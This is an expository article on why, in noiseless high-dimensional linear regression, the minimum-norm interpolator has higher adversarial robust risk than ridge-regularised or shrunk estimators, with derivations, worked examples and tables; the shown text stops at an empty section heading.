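# Why interpolation can harm robustness in high-dimensional linear models even without label noise

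## Exact fitting, regularisation and the two kinds of test error

Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each measurement in a list by a weight and adding up the results. A model with more weights than training examples is overparameterised, and it can nearly always reproduce every training label exactly. An estimator that does this is an interpolator. Statistics courses have long taught students to distrust interpolators, because real labels contain random error, which an interpolator also reproduces. The usual remedy is regularisation, which accepts some misfit on the training data in exchange for smaller or simpler weights.

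Large neural networks weakened that advice. Many of them fit their training data exactly and still predict well on new data, and theorists later found similar behaviour in linear models, where they could calculate it. Most of this work measured error on fresh inputs of the same kind as the training inputs. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) studied the error when an adversary may change each test input slightly before the model receives it. Noise in the training labels is the standard reason to avoid an exact fit, but they proved that a regularised linear model can have lower error of this kind than the interpolator even when the labels contain no noise.

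### The linear model and its many exact fits

Each input $x$ is a vector of $d$ independent draws from the standard normal distribution. Such inputs are isotropic, meaning that they spread equally in every direction, so no direction is easier to learn than any other. A fixed vector $\theta^\star$, the true parameter, scaled to length 1, determines the labels without noise. In regression the label is the inner product $y = \langle \theta^\star, x\rangle$, and in classification it is the sign of that inner product.

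The learner is given $n$ input-label pairs, with $n$ smaller than $d$, and has to estimate $\theta^\star$. An exact fit is any vector $\theta$ that satisfies $\langle\theta, x_i\rangle = y_i$ for every training example. These are $n$ equations in $d$ unknowns, and their solutions form an affine subspace of dimension $d-n$.

The smallest case has two dimensions and one example. Let $\theta^\star = (1, 0)$ and let the single training input be $(1, 1)$, so that its label is 1. Every vector whose coordinates add up to 1 fits this example exactly, including the truth $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(2,-1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$. The data don't determine which of them is the truth. The shortest exact fit is $(0.5, 0.5)$, with length about 0.71. It lies where the perpendicular from the origin meets the line of exact fits, and it has the same direction as the training input.

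This shortest exact fit is the minimum-norm interpolator. In any number of dimensions, it equals the projection of $\theta^\star$ onto the span of the training inputs, which is the set of all their weighted sums. Its error is the part of $\theta^\star$ outside that span, a fact that *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses in its analysis of noiseless regression. The estimator therefore matches $\theta^\star$ along every direction in the span and is zero along every direction orthogonal to it. In the example, it matches $\theta^\star$ along $(1,1)$ and is zero along $(1,-1)$.

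### Ridge regression and early stopping

Ridge regression adds a charge for length to the training error:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i - \langle\theta, x_i\rangle\big)^2 + \lambda\|\theta\|_2^2 .$$

In the two-dimensional example, the ridge solution is $(1,1)/(2+\lambda)$, so a larger penalty $\lambda$ gives smaller weights and a larger training error. A penalty of 0.5 gives $(0.4, 0.4)$, which predicts 0.8 for the training input whose label is 1. Any positive penalty leaves some training error (unless all the labels are zero), so ridge regression does not interpolate.

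As $\lambda$ falls to zero, the solution rises to $(0.5, 0.5)$, the minimum-norm interpolator, and ridge solutions converge to this interpolator in general. The ridge solution always lies in the span of the training inputs, because a component outside the span would add length without changing any training prediction. As the penalty vanishes, training error carries more weight relative to length, and in the limit it falls to zero. The limit is therefore an exact fit inside the span, and the minimum-norm interpolator is the only such fit. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, call it the "ridgeless" estimator because it is the limit of ridge regression as the penalty vanishes.

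Gradient descent reaches the same vector without any explicit penalty. It starts at $\theta = 0$ and repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the squared training error. Every step is a weighted sum of training inputs, so the estimate stays in their span, and with a small enough step size it converges to an exact fit. Hastie and colleagues give the full argument. Early stopping ends the run before convergence, while the training error is still positive.

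Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, solve gradient descent exactly for infinitely small steps, which allows a direct comparison with ridge regression. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs. The eigenvectors of $X^\top X/n$ are the directions along which the training inputs vary independently. Along a direction where the inputs have variance $s$, ridge regression keeps a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the minimum-norm solution, and gradient descent stopped at time $t$ keeps $1-e^{-ts}$. The first fraction rises to 1 as $\lambda$ goes to zero and the second as $t$ goes to infinity, and both methods shrink the low-variance directions most. Setting $\lambda = 1/t$ makes the fractions roughly similar but never identical. In the two-dimensional example $s$ is 2, so a penalty of 1 keeps 67% of the minimum-norm solution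 and stopping at time 1 keeps 86%.

### Letting the dimension grow with the sample

Exact results for random data require a limit. The theory lets the dimension $d$ and the number of examples $n$ go to infinity while their ratio $d/n$ tends to a constant $\gamma$, the overparameterisation ratio. For example, $\gamma = 8$ describes a problem with 8,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples, or one with 80,000 and 10,000. When $\gamma > 1$, there are too few examples to span the space even as the problem grows. The classical limit, which holds $d$ fixed while $n$ grows, is unsuitable because $d$ examples determine $\theta^\star$ exactly when there is no noise.

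The estimate depends on the random draw of training inputs, but quantities such as its length converge to fixed values as $n$ and $d$ grow with $d/n \to \gamma$. The simplest of these limits follow from symmetry. Because the inputs are isotropic, their span is a uniformly random $n$-dimensional subspace, and projecting any fixed vector onto it preserves, on average, a fraction $n/d$ of the vector's squared length. The minimum-norm interpolator is the projection of $\theta^\star$ onto this span, so its squared length tends to $1/\gamma$ and its squared distance from $\theta^\star$ tends to $1 - 1/\gamma$. At $\gamma = 8$, the interpolator recovers an eighth of the squared length of $\theta^\star$.

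Infinite dimensions are an idealisation, but this appears harmless for regression. When Donhauser and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 training examples, the measured errors were close to the limiting curves.

### Standard risk and robust risk

The standard risk is the expected test error on a fresh, unaltered input $X$ from the training distribution. For regression with squared loss it is

$$R(\hat\theta) = \mathbb{E}_X\big(\langle\hat\theta, X\rangle - \langle\theta^\star, X\rangle\big)^2 = \|\hat\theta - \theta^\star\|_2^2 .$$

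The second equality holds because the coordinates of $X$ are independent with variance 1, so the standard risk is the squared distance between the estimate and $\theta^\star$. By Pythagoras' theorem, this squared distance is the sum of a parallel error and an orthogonal error. The parallel error is the squared error of the estimate along $\theta^\star$. The orthogonal error is the squared length of the part of the estimate at right angles to $\theta^\star$, where the correct value is zero. For the fit $(0.5, 0.5)$ to the truth $(1, 0)$, each error is 0.25 and the standard risk is 0.5. Because the two errors have equal weight, an error of a given size adds the same amount to the standard risk whether the model underuses the right direction or uses a wrong one.

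For classification, the standard risk is the probability that the model predicts the wrong sign. It depends only on the direction of the estimated weight vector, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the sign of any prediction.

The robust risk lets an adversary add a perturbation $\delta$ to each test input, with full knowledge of the input and the model, and counts the worst result:

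$$R_\epsilon(\hat\theta) = \mathbb{E}_X \max_{\delta\,\in\, U(\epsilon)} \big(\langle\hat\theta, X+\delta\rangle - \langle\theta^\star, X\rangle\big)^2 .$$

The prediction uses the altered input, while the label stays that of the original. For regression Donhauser and colleagues allow the perturbations

$$U(\epsilon) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ \langle\theta^\star,\delta\rangle = 0\}.$$

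The number $\epsilon$ caps the size of the change to an input. The regression experiments use 0.4, which is small compared with the typical input length of about 89 in 8,000 dimensions. The regression maximum has a closed form for Gaussian inputs. Classification uses the 0-1 loss and caps the change to each coordinate separately, as most experiments on images do.

A linear model can fit a training point exactly and still be wrong at nearby points. In the small example, the fit $(0.5, 0.5)$ correctly predicts the label of its training input $(1,1)$. If the adversary moves that input to $(1, 1.4)$, the true label is still 1 because it depends only on the first coordinate, but the model predicts 1.2.

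### Perturbations that leave the correct label alone

A perturbation is consistent if $\langle\theta^\star,\delta\rangle = 0$, because moving the input at right angles to the true parameter does not change the correct label. Raghunathan and colleagues had used a more general definition, in which a perturbation is consistent if the distribution of labels is the same before and after it. They were thinking of images, where a change too small for a person to notice does not change the correct label. An accurate and robust classifier therefore exists in principle, since a person is one. An inconsistent perturbation is limited only in size, so it may change the correct label.

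Whether the perturbations are consistent matters a great deal here. Under consistent perturbations, $\langle\theta^\star, X+\delta\rangle = \langle\theta^\star, X\rangle$, so the true parameter has zero robust risk. Any robust risk an estimator has therefore comes from its difference from $\theta^\star$.

Under inconsistent perturbations, however, even the true parameter $\theta^\star$ has an error of $\epsilon^2$, because an adversary who moves the input by $\epsilon$ along $\theta^\star$ changes its prediction by $\epsilon$, while the definition still compares that prediction with the old label. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, analysed this version with noisy labels and found that, given unlimited data, the best vector is a shortened copy of the true parameter. With zero noise, their risk formula gives the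 true parameter a lower risk than its shortened copies until $\epsilon$ passes $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.8. Beyond that, some shortened copies have lower risk. Since this measure may favour vectors merely for being short, any benefit it shows from a ridge penalty could come from the measure itself, so it is a poor way to test whether the penalty helps.

In published replies to the paper's reviewers, Donhauser quotes one who called consistency a strong assumption, doubted that it carries over to models without a linear ground truth, and saw no reason for an adversary to respect it. A real attacker has no such reason, but the restriction only removes options, so an unrestricted attacker could cause any given model at least as much error. The consistent robust risk is also relevant without an attacker. Donhauser and colleagues show that it is an upper bound on the error after the average input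 shifts by up to $\epsilon$ in a direction irrelevant to the label, which is an ordinary occurrence for a deployed model.

### Why regularisation seemed to have nothing left to do

For standard risk the case against ridge regression in high dimensions is strong, and part of it is a theorem. Suppose for a moment that the labels do contain random error with variance $\sigma^2$. Hastie and colleagues show that the minimum-norm interpolator then has a standard risk of

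$$1 - \frac{1}{\gamma} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1} \qquad\text{for } \gamma > 1 .$$

The last term is the variance, which is the error from fitting noise. It becomes very large when $d$ is close to $n$ and falls towards zero as $\gamma$ grows, because with more dimensions the shortest exact fit can absorb the noise using smaller weights. Overparameterisation alone therefore reduces the variance, which people used to rely on the penalty to do.

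The best ridge penalty in this model is $\lambda = \sigma^2\gamma$, an optimum that Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, had also derived. Putting $\sigma^2 = 0.2$ into the formulas of Hastie and colleagues gives these standard risks:

| $\gamma$ | Minimum-norm interpolator, $\sigma^2 = 0.2$ | Best ridge penalty, $\sigma^2 = 0.2$ | Minimum-norm interpolator, no noise |
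|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.904 | 0.898 | 0.875 |

At $\gamma = 1.2$ the penalty removes well over half of the error, but at $\gamma = 8$ it removes less than 1%. The best penalty gets larger as $\gamma$ grows, even though it helps less. The interpolator still predicts poorly at $\gamma = 8$, where its risk is 0.904, not much better than the risk of 1 from predicting zero for every input. *On the Optimal Weighted $\ell_2$ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (Wu and Xu, 2020) explains why the best penalty is even negative in some models with correlated inputs.

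Without noise, the formula for the best penalty gives zero. Ridge regression fails to recover a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+s)$ of the true parameter along a direction where the training inputs have variance $s$. This fraction grows with $\lambda$ where $s > 0$ and is always 1 where $s = 0$, so a larger penalty worsens every direction the data cover and improves none. Standard risk is the sum of the squared fractions, each weighted by the squared component of $\theta^\star$ in that direction, so the smallest penalty gives the lowest risk for every training set, in any dimension. *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) shows that, in the high-dimensional limit, no positive penalty gets the error below the interpolator's, which is $(1 - n/d)\|\theta^\star\|_2^2$.

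### The origin of the question

Adversarial test error did not fit this account. Rice, Wong and Kolter had reported in 2020 that deep networks trained on images can get worse on adversarially altered test inputs while their training loss is still falling, and that stopping training early helps. This is called robust overfitting. One possible explanation was label noise. An adversary amplifies estimation errors, so a variance too small to matter for standard risk might still matter for robust risk. Others attributed robust overfitting to networks learning jagged decision boundaries. A linear model trained on noiseless labels has neither label noise nor a jagged boundary, so it provides a clean test of both explanations.

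Donhauser, Tifrea, Michael Aerni, Reinhard Heckel and Fanny Yang first published the results of that test in two workshop papers at the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning. *Surprising benefits of ridge regularization for noiseless regression* reports that, for the squared loss, a positive ridge penalty minimises the robust risk. *Maximizing the Robust Margin Provably Overfits on Noiseless Data* finds that, for classifiers trained on adversarially altered examples, driving the training loss to zero is worse than regularising. Their NeurIPS paper later that year combines the two. There has been little follow-up work. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026), which examines whether interpolation is itself a source of fragility, still describes the literature on the link between interpolation and robustness as limited.

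The finding is odd, as Donhauser and colleagues acknowledge. The minimum-norm interpolator is already too short, with a length of about 0.35 at $\gamma = 8$ against 1 for the true vector, and a ridge penalty shortens it further. If the smallest exact fit has a high robust risk, one might suspect that preferring small vectors suits the problem badly, and that a stronger preference would do more harm.

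In the two-dimensional example, a penalty of 0.5 moves the estimate from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.4, 0.4)$ and raises the standard risk from 0.50 to 0.52, as the conventional view predicts. The parallel error rises from 0.25 to 0.36, but the orthogonal error falls from 0.25 to 0.16. The orthogonal error is in the second coordinate, the only one that a consistent perturbation can change.

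## Why an attacker can exploit the minimum-norm interpolator

A consistent perturbation can change a model's prediction only if the model puts weight on directions orthogonal to the true parameter. The minimum-norm interpolator does this even when the labels are noiseless. Donhauser and colleagues give a closed-form expression for the resulting robust risk. A short calculation using this expression and some geometry shows that slightly shrinking the interpolator lowers its robust risk.

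### The worst change to one input

Take a model $\theta$ and a test input $x$. Before the attack, the model's error on this input is the residual

$$r = \langle\theta, x\rangle - \langle\theta^\star, x\rangle .$$

The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ with length at most $\epsilon$ and $\langle\theta^\star,\delta\rangle = 0$, so the label stays the same. The prediction moves by $\langle\theta,\delta\rangle$, which changes the error from $r$ to $r + \langle\theta,\delta\rangle$.

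To find the largest possible change in the prediction, we split the estimate into $\theta = w\,\theta^\star + \theta_\perp$, where $w = \langle\theta,\theta^\star\rangle$ is the weight on the true direction and $\theta_\perp$ is the remainder, orthogonal to $\theta^\star$. Because $\delta$ is also orthogonal to $\theta^\star$, the first part contributes nothing to $\langle\theta,\delta\rangle$, and the prediction changes by $\langle\theta_\perp,\delta\rangle$. Since $\delta$ has length at most $\epsilon$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of this change to $\epsilon\|\theta_\perp\|_2$. The attacker reaches this limit by choosing a $\delta$ of length $\epsilon$ that points along $\theta_\perp$ or directly against it.

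The attacker still has to choose between these two directions. If the prediction is already too high, pushing it up makes the error larger, and if it is too low, pushing it down does. Either way the movement adds to the absolute residual:

$$\max_{\delta}\,\big(r + \langle\theta,\delta\rangle\big)^2 = \big(|r| + \epsilon\|\theta_\perp\|_2\big)^2 .$$

When the truth is $(1, 0)$ and the fit is $(0.5, 0.5)$, the part of the fit orthogonal to the truth is $(0, 0.5)$. An attacker with $\epsilon = 0.4$ can therefore add 0.2 to the absolute error on any input. On the training input $(1,1)$, where the residual is zero, this gives the prediction of 1.2 from the earlier example.

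Apart from its sign, the worst perturbation is the same for every input. An attacker who knows $\theta_\perp$ only has to find out whether the model's prediction for a given input is too high or too low. With 8,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the worst perturbation of size 0.4 moves the interpolator's prediction by about 0.13. A random perturbation of the same size typically moves it by only about 0.0015, because in so many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to $\theta_\perp$.

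### Averaging over test inputs

Expanding the square gives three terms:

$$\big(|r| + \epsilon\|\theta_\perp\|_2\big)^2 = r^2 + 2\epsilon\|\theta_\perp\|_2\,|r| + \epsilon^2\|\theta_\perp\|_2^2 .$$

Only $r$ depends on the test input. It equals $\langle\theta-\theta^\star, X\rangle$, a weighted sum of independent standard normal variables, so it is itself normal with mean zero. Its variance is $\|\theta-\theta^\star\|_2^2$, which is the standard risk. Write $S$ for the standard risk and $O = \|\theta_\perp\|_2^2$ for the orthogonal error. The average of $r^2$ is then $S$, and the average of $|r|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sqrt{S}$. The constant $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.798, is the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable, as Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, point out for a closely related formula. The robust risk is therefore

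$$R_\epsilon(\theta) = S + \epsilon^2 O + 2\epsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{S\,O} .$$

For the fit $(0.5, 0.5)$, $S$ is 0.5 and $O$ is 0.25. At $\epsilon = 0.4$, the three terms are 0.500, 0.040 and 0.226, which add up to 0.766. Most of the increase caused by the attacker comes from the last term, the product of the model's existing error and the amount the attacker can shift the prediction.

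The standard risk is the sum of the parallel error $A = (1-w)^2$ and the orthogonal error, so the formula can also take the form that Donhauser and colleagues use to explain their result:

$$R_\epsilon(\theta) = A + (1+\epsilon^2)\,O + 2\epsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{O\,(A+O)} .$$

Under attack, orthogonal error adds more to the risk than parallel error of the same size. Consider two models with the same standard risk of 0.25. The first is half the true parameter, $0.5\,\theta^\star$, so all its error is parallel. The second is the true parameter plus an orthogonal component of length 0.5. At $\epsilon = 0.4$, the first model's risk is still 0.25 because it has no orthogonal component for the attacker to exploit, while the second model's risk rises to 0.45.

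Scetbon and Dohmatob also simplify the formula by replacing $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ with 1. This gives a perfect square, $(\sqrt{S} + \epsilon\sqrt{O})^2$, which exceeds the exact value by at most about 11%. They prove this approximation for attacks limited only in size, but the same algebra applies to consistent attacks. The attack therefore adds approximately $\epsilon$ times the length of the orthogonal part to the model's typical error.

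### If the attacker may also change the correct label

Suppose now that the perturbation is limited only in size. The derivation is the same except that the part of $\theta$ along $\theta^\star$ no longer drops out, so the attacker can move the prediction by $\epsilon\|\theta\|_2$, the length of the whole estimate. Javanmard and colleagues had already derived this version:

$$R^{\text{inc}}_\epsilon(\theta) = S + \epsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2 + 2\epsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{S}\,\|\theta\|_2 .$$

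Since $\|\theta\|_2^2 = w^2 + O$, this risk penalises weight on the true direction in the same way as weight on wrong ones. A consistent attacker cannot increase the risk of the model $0.5\,\theta^\star$ above 0.25, but this risk rates the same model at 0.45 when $\epsilon = 0.4$.

Under a strong enough attack of this kind, the best model ignores the input. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (Xing, Zhang and Cheng, 2020) shows that for isotropic inputs, the zero vector has the lowest inconsistent risk once $\epsilon$ reaches $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, about 1.25, even when $\theta^\star$ is known exactly.

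This measure also resembles the objective of ridge regression. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) shows that it always lies between one and two times $S + \epsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2$, which is a prediction error plus a penalty on squared length. The consistent risk, by contrast, penalizes only the part of $\theta$ orthogonal to $\theta^\star$. Shortening a vector that points along $\theta^\star$ only increases this risk, so if shrinking the interpolator lowers it, the interpolator must point partly in wrong directions.

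### If only the average input moves

The robust risk also bounds the error after a shift in the average input, which may happen when a camera ages or a hospital recalibrates an instrument. Donhauser and colleagues prove that if every test input shifts by the same vector $\delta$, orthogonal to $\theta^\star$ and of length at most $\epsilon$, the expected error is at most $R_\epsilon(\theta)$.

An attacker who can choose a perturbation for each input can choose the same one every time, so the attacker does at least as much damage as the worst common shift. This argument works for both classification and regression.

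For regression one can calculate how much slack the bound has. Under a common shift the error on an input is $r + \langle\theta,\delta\rangle$, where the second part is now a constant. The residual is zero on average, so the cross term vanishes when one averages the square. The worst common shift gives

$$\max_\delta\,\mathbb{E}\big(r + \langle\theta,\delta\rangle\big)^2 = S + \epsilon^2 O .$$

The robust risk differs by the $\sqrt{SO}$ term, which is the largest part of the damage in the example. A shift of size 0.4 raises the error of the fit $(0.5,0.5)$ from 0.50 to 0.54, whereas an attacker raises it to 0.77. A shifted mean moves all predictions in the same direction, so it reduces about as many errors as it increases. The lemma is correct, but the robust risk greatly overestimates the harm from such a shift.

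The lemma is also worded too broadly. Donhauser and colleagues define the shifted distributions by their means alone, but in the proof they treat each one as a translated copy of the original. The bound fails without that condition. For example, a distribution with the same mean and ten times the spread satisfies their definition but multiplies the standard risk by 100.

### Orthogonal error without any noise

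The formula applies to any linear model, but to use it for the minimum-norm interpolator we need the interpolator's orthogonal error. The interpolator is $P\theta^\star$, where $P$ projects onto the span of the training inputs. In high dimensions, its squared length $q = \|P\theta^\star\|_2^2$ is close to $n/d = 1/\gamma$, whatever the direction of $\theta^\star$. The results below therefore hold whether $\theta^\star$ has a few large coordinates or many small ones.

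The weight of the interpolator on the true direction is $\langle P\theta^\star, \theta^\star\rangle$. Split $\theta^\star$ into $P\theta^\star$ and the part outside the span. The outside part is at right angles to $P\theta^\star$, so the inner product equals $\langle P\theta^\star, P\theta^\star\rangle = q$. The component along $\theta^\star$ thus has length $q$ and squared length $q^2$. The interpolator's total squared length is $q$, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the rest:

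$$O = q - q^2 = q(1-q), \qquad A = (1-q)^2, \qquad S = A + O = 1-q .$$

The orthogonal error is zero only if $q$ is 0 or 1, meaning the data contain no information about $\theta^\star$ or determine it completely. Otherwise, the interpolator has a component orthogonal to $\theta^\star$, even though the labels are correct and it fits them exactly. This component makes up a fraction $1-q$ of the interpolator's squared length. At $\gamma = 8$, that fraction is seven eighths, and the angle between the interpolator and $\theta^\star$ is about 69 degrees.

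In the two-dimensional example, the coordinates of the single training input $(1,1)$ are equal, so the data cannot show which of them produced the label. The smallest exact fit splits the weight equally, so the first coordinate gets half the weight it should have, and the second, which should have none, gets the other half. In high dimensions the same thing happens across thousands of directions. With fewer examples than dimensions, many irrelevant directions happen to vary together with the relevant one in the training sample, and each receives a little of its weight. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2019) calls this the "bleeding" of the signal into other features, and treats it as a cause of poor prediction separate from fitting noise.

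Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same projection. They infer that without noise the interpolator is "always robust to adversarial attacks" because it is a projection of the true parameter, and they attribute the lack of robustness to the fitting of noise. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as robust. They study noisy data for which, as the sample grows, the standard risk goes to zero but the adversarial risk goes to infinity. Without noise, the adversarial risk cannot diverge in this way, because a projection is never longer than the original vector and $q(1-q)$ is at most one quarter. Their claim is therefore correct if "robust" means that the risk stays bounded, but wrong if it means that an attacker can do no harm or that a regularised model could not do better.

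### Shortening the interpolator

Donhauser and colleagues regularise with a ridge penalty, whose effect in high dimensions takes more mathematics to calculate. A simpler way to regularise is to multiply the interpolator by a number $c$ between 0 and 1. The resulting model, $c\,P\theta^\star$, predicts $c$ times each training label, so it no longer fits the training data exactly.

Its orthogonal part is $c$ times that of the interpolator, so the orthogonal error becomes

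$$O(c) = c^2 q(1-q) .$$

For the standard risk, split the error vector $\theta^\star - cP\theta^\star$ into a part outside the span and a part inside it. The outside part is what the data miss about $\theta^\star$, with squared length $1-q$, and rescaling does not affect it. The inside part is $(1-c)P\theta^\star$, with squared length $(1-c)^2q$. The two are at right angles, so

$$S(c) = (1-q) + (1-c)^2 q .$$

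The standard risk is lowest at $c = 1$, so the interpolator has the right length for unperturbed inputs, but the risk curve is flat at that point. Shortening the interpolator by 1% raises $S$ by $0.0001\,q$, and shortening it by 0.1% raises $S$ by a hundredth of that amount. The orthogonal error falls by about 2% for the first 1% of shortening, and halving the step roughly halves this decrease. For a small enough step, the decrease in $O$ therefore exceeds the increase in $S$ by any chosen factor.

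To make this a proof, insert $S(c)$ and $O(c)$ into the robust risk and take the derivative at $c=1$. The derivative of $S$ is zero there. What remains is

$$\frac{dR_\epsilon}{dc}\bigg|_{c=1} = 2\epsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,(1-q)\sqrt{q} \;+\; 2\epsilon^2 q(1-q) .$$

Both terms are positive for any attack size $\epsilon > 0$, however small, and any $q$ strictly between 0 and 1. The robust risk is therefore still rising as $c$ reaches 1, so some smaller $c$ gives a lower risk.

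For $q = 1/2$ and $\epsilon = 0.4$, which is the two-dimensional example again, the formula gives these values:

| $c$ | Standard risk $S$ | Orthogonal error $O$ | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (interpolator) | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.766 |
| 0.9 | 0.505 | 0.203 | 0.742 |
| 0.75 | 0.531 | 0.141 | 0.728 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.063 | 0.761 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |

Robust risk is lowest when $c$ is near 0.75. It is 0.728 there, 5% below the interpolator's, but standard risk rises from 0.500 to 0.531. Even a model half the interpolator's length has a slightly lower robust risk than the interpolator.

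The advantage does not extend to the training inputs. An attacker who moves the input $(1,1)$ to $(1, 0.6)$ lowers the interpolator's prediction from 1 to 0.8, an error of 0.2. The same attack lowers the prediction of the rescaled model $(0.375, 0.375)$ from 0.75 to 0.6, an error of 0.4. But test inputs are fresh draws, so the interpolator's zero residual on the training inputs does not protect it there. On test inputs, its residual has a standard deviation of about 0.71.

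The best $c$ depends only on $q$ and $\epsilon$. A learner who knows that the inputs are isotropic can estimate $q$ by $n/d$ and calculate the right amount of shortening without knowing anything more about $\theta^\star$. At $\epsilon = 0.4$ the best amount changes a great deal with the overparameterisation ratio:

| $\gamma$ | Best $c$ | Robust risk, interpolator | Robust risk, best $c$ | Standard risk, interpolator | Standard risk, best $c$ |
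|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.92 | 0.340 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.766 | 0.728 | 0.500 | 0.531 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.019 | 0.944 | 0.750 | 0.818 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 1.090 | 0.997 | 0.875 | 0.963 |

A model that predicts zero for every input has a risk of 1, with or without an attack. At $\gamma = 4$ the interpolator already does worse than this under attack, although it does clearly better on unperturbed inputs. At $\gamma = 8$ shortening the interpolator removes almost 9% of its robust risk, but mainly by moving its predictions toward zero. The best rescaled model has a sixth of the interpolator's length, and its robust risk is only 0.3% lower than the zero vector's. The derivative of the robust risk at $c = 0$ is negative only when $\gamma$ is below $1 + \pi/(2\epsilon^2)$, or 10.8 at this attack size, so $c = 0$ is the best choice for larger ratios.

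The gain also falls quickly as the attack weakens, roughly in proportion to $\epsilon^2$ for small $\epsilon$. At $q = 1/2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the best rescaling lowers the robust risk from 0.559 to 0.557, about 0.3%. Shortening also helps against a common shift of the mean, where the worst-case risk is $S + \epsilon^2O$, but at $\epsilon = 0.4$ it lowers the risk only from 0.540 to 0.537.

The claim that shortening helps against every attack, however weak, relies on isotropic inputs. *Shrinkage to Infinity* (Freeman, 2025) studies the same rescaled interpolator without an attacker. It confirms that $c = 1$ is best for noiseless isotropic inputs, but proves that the standard risk can be lowest at some $c$ above 1 when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others and the true parameter lies mostly along the high-variance directions. In that case $S$ is decreasing at $c =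 1$, so even a small amount of shortening raises the standard risk to first order, and if the attack is weak enough, this increase outweighs the gain in robustness.

### No better direction in the data

Although the minimum-norm interpolator points far from the truth, a short argument shows that its direction is not its main fault when it is compared with other estimators in the span of the training inputs. These include every ridge solution and every point that gradient descent passes through from zero. Among these estimators, the interpolator's direction is therefore no reason to look for a different kind of estimator instead of shortening it.

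Any vector in the span has the form $cP\theta^\star + u$, where $u$ lies in the span and is orthogonal to $P\theta^\star$. The vector $u$ is also orthogonal to $\theta^\star$, because $\theta^\star - P\theta^\star$ is orthogonal to the span. Adding $u$ therefore increases the orthogonal error by $\|u\|_2^2$ and leaves the parallel error unchanged, so the standard risk also rises by $\|u\|_2^2$. The robust risk increases with both $S$ and $O$, so the best choice is $u = 0$.

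For every attack size, including zero, the best estimator in the span is thus $cP\theta^\star$ for some number $c$. If $c > 1$, the estimator is worse than the interpolator in both $S$ and $O$, and if $c < 0$, it is worse than the zero vector in both. The best $c$ is therefore between 0 and 1.

Estimators with a component outside the span of the training inputs need a separate argument. They include every other exact fit, each of which equals $P\theta^\star + v$ for some $v$ orthogonal to all training inputs. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* notes that earlier results concern one particular interpolator and leave open whether another would be more robust. The true parameter is more robust, since it is also an exact fit and has zero robust risk.

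A learner cannot tell from the data which way the part of $\theta^\star$ outside the span points, because the labels depend only on $P\theta^\star$ and would be the same if that part were reversed. Suppose the learner considers both directions equally likely and adds a guess $v$ for the outside part to $cP\theta^\star$. Gaussian inputs and a limit on Euclidean length have no preferred direction, so reversing the outside part of $\theta^\star$ has the same effect on the risk as reversing $v$. The learner's average risk over the two cases is therefore the average of the risks of $cP\theta^\star + v$ and $cP\theta^\star - v$ against the actual $\theta^\star$. Because the robust risk is a convex function of the estimate, this average is at least the risk at the midpoint, $cP\theta^\star$, so adding $v$ cannot lower the average risk.

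A learner with outside knowledge of $\theta^\star$ can do better. If only a few coordinates of $\theta^\star$ are nonzero, methods that look for a fit with few features can recover it from fewer examples than dimensions. Muthukumar and colleagues note that in high dimensions, even without noise, recovery is possible only when the true parameter has such structure. Without such knowledge, $P\theta^\star$ has the best direction available, and the learner can improve only its length.

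### Why a stronger preference for small vectors helps

The minimum-norm interpolator is already much shorter than the true parameter, yet a penalty that shortens it further makes it more robust. Comparing total lengths is misleading because the interpolator is too short along $\theta^\star$ and too long at right angles to it. At $\gamma = 8$, its component along $\theta^\star$ is 0.125 instead of 1, and its orthogonal part has length 0.33 instead of 0. Rescaling multiplies both by the same factor, so shortening the interpolator reduces the orthogonal error but increases the parallel error. For a small reduction from the interpolator's own length, these two changes are almost exactly equal in size. That length is therefore best for standard risk, which weights both errors equally. Under attack, the orthogonal error has more weight, so the best length is shorter.

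Preferring small vectors has two effects, which need to be judged separately when asking whether the preference suits the problem. It keeps the estimate inside the span of the training inputs, which is the right choice with or without an attacker. It would also shorten the estimate, but the exact fit prevents this, because $P\theta^\star$ is the only vector in the span that reproduces the labels. A ridge penalty removes the requirement of an exact fit. It shrinks low-variance directions most, so it slightly changes the estimate's direction as well as its length, and even the best penalty cannot quite match the best rescaling of $P\theta^\star$.

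## What a ridge penalty gains and costs in regression

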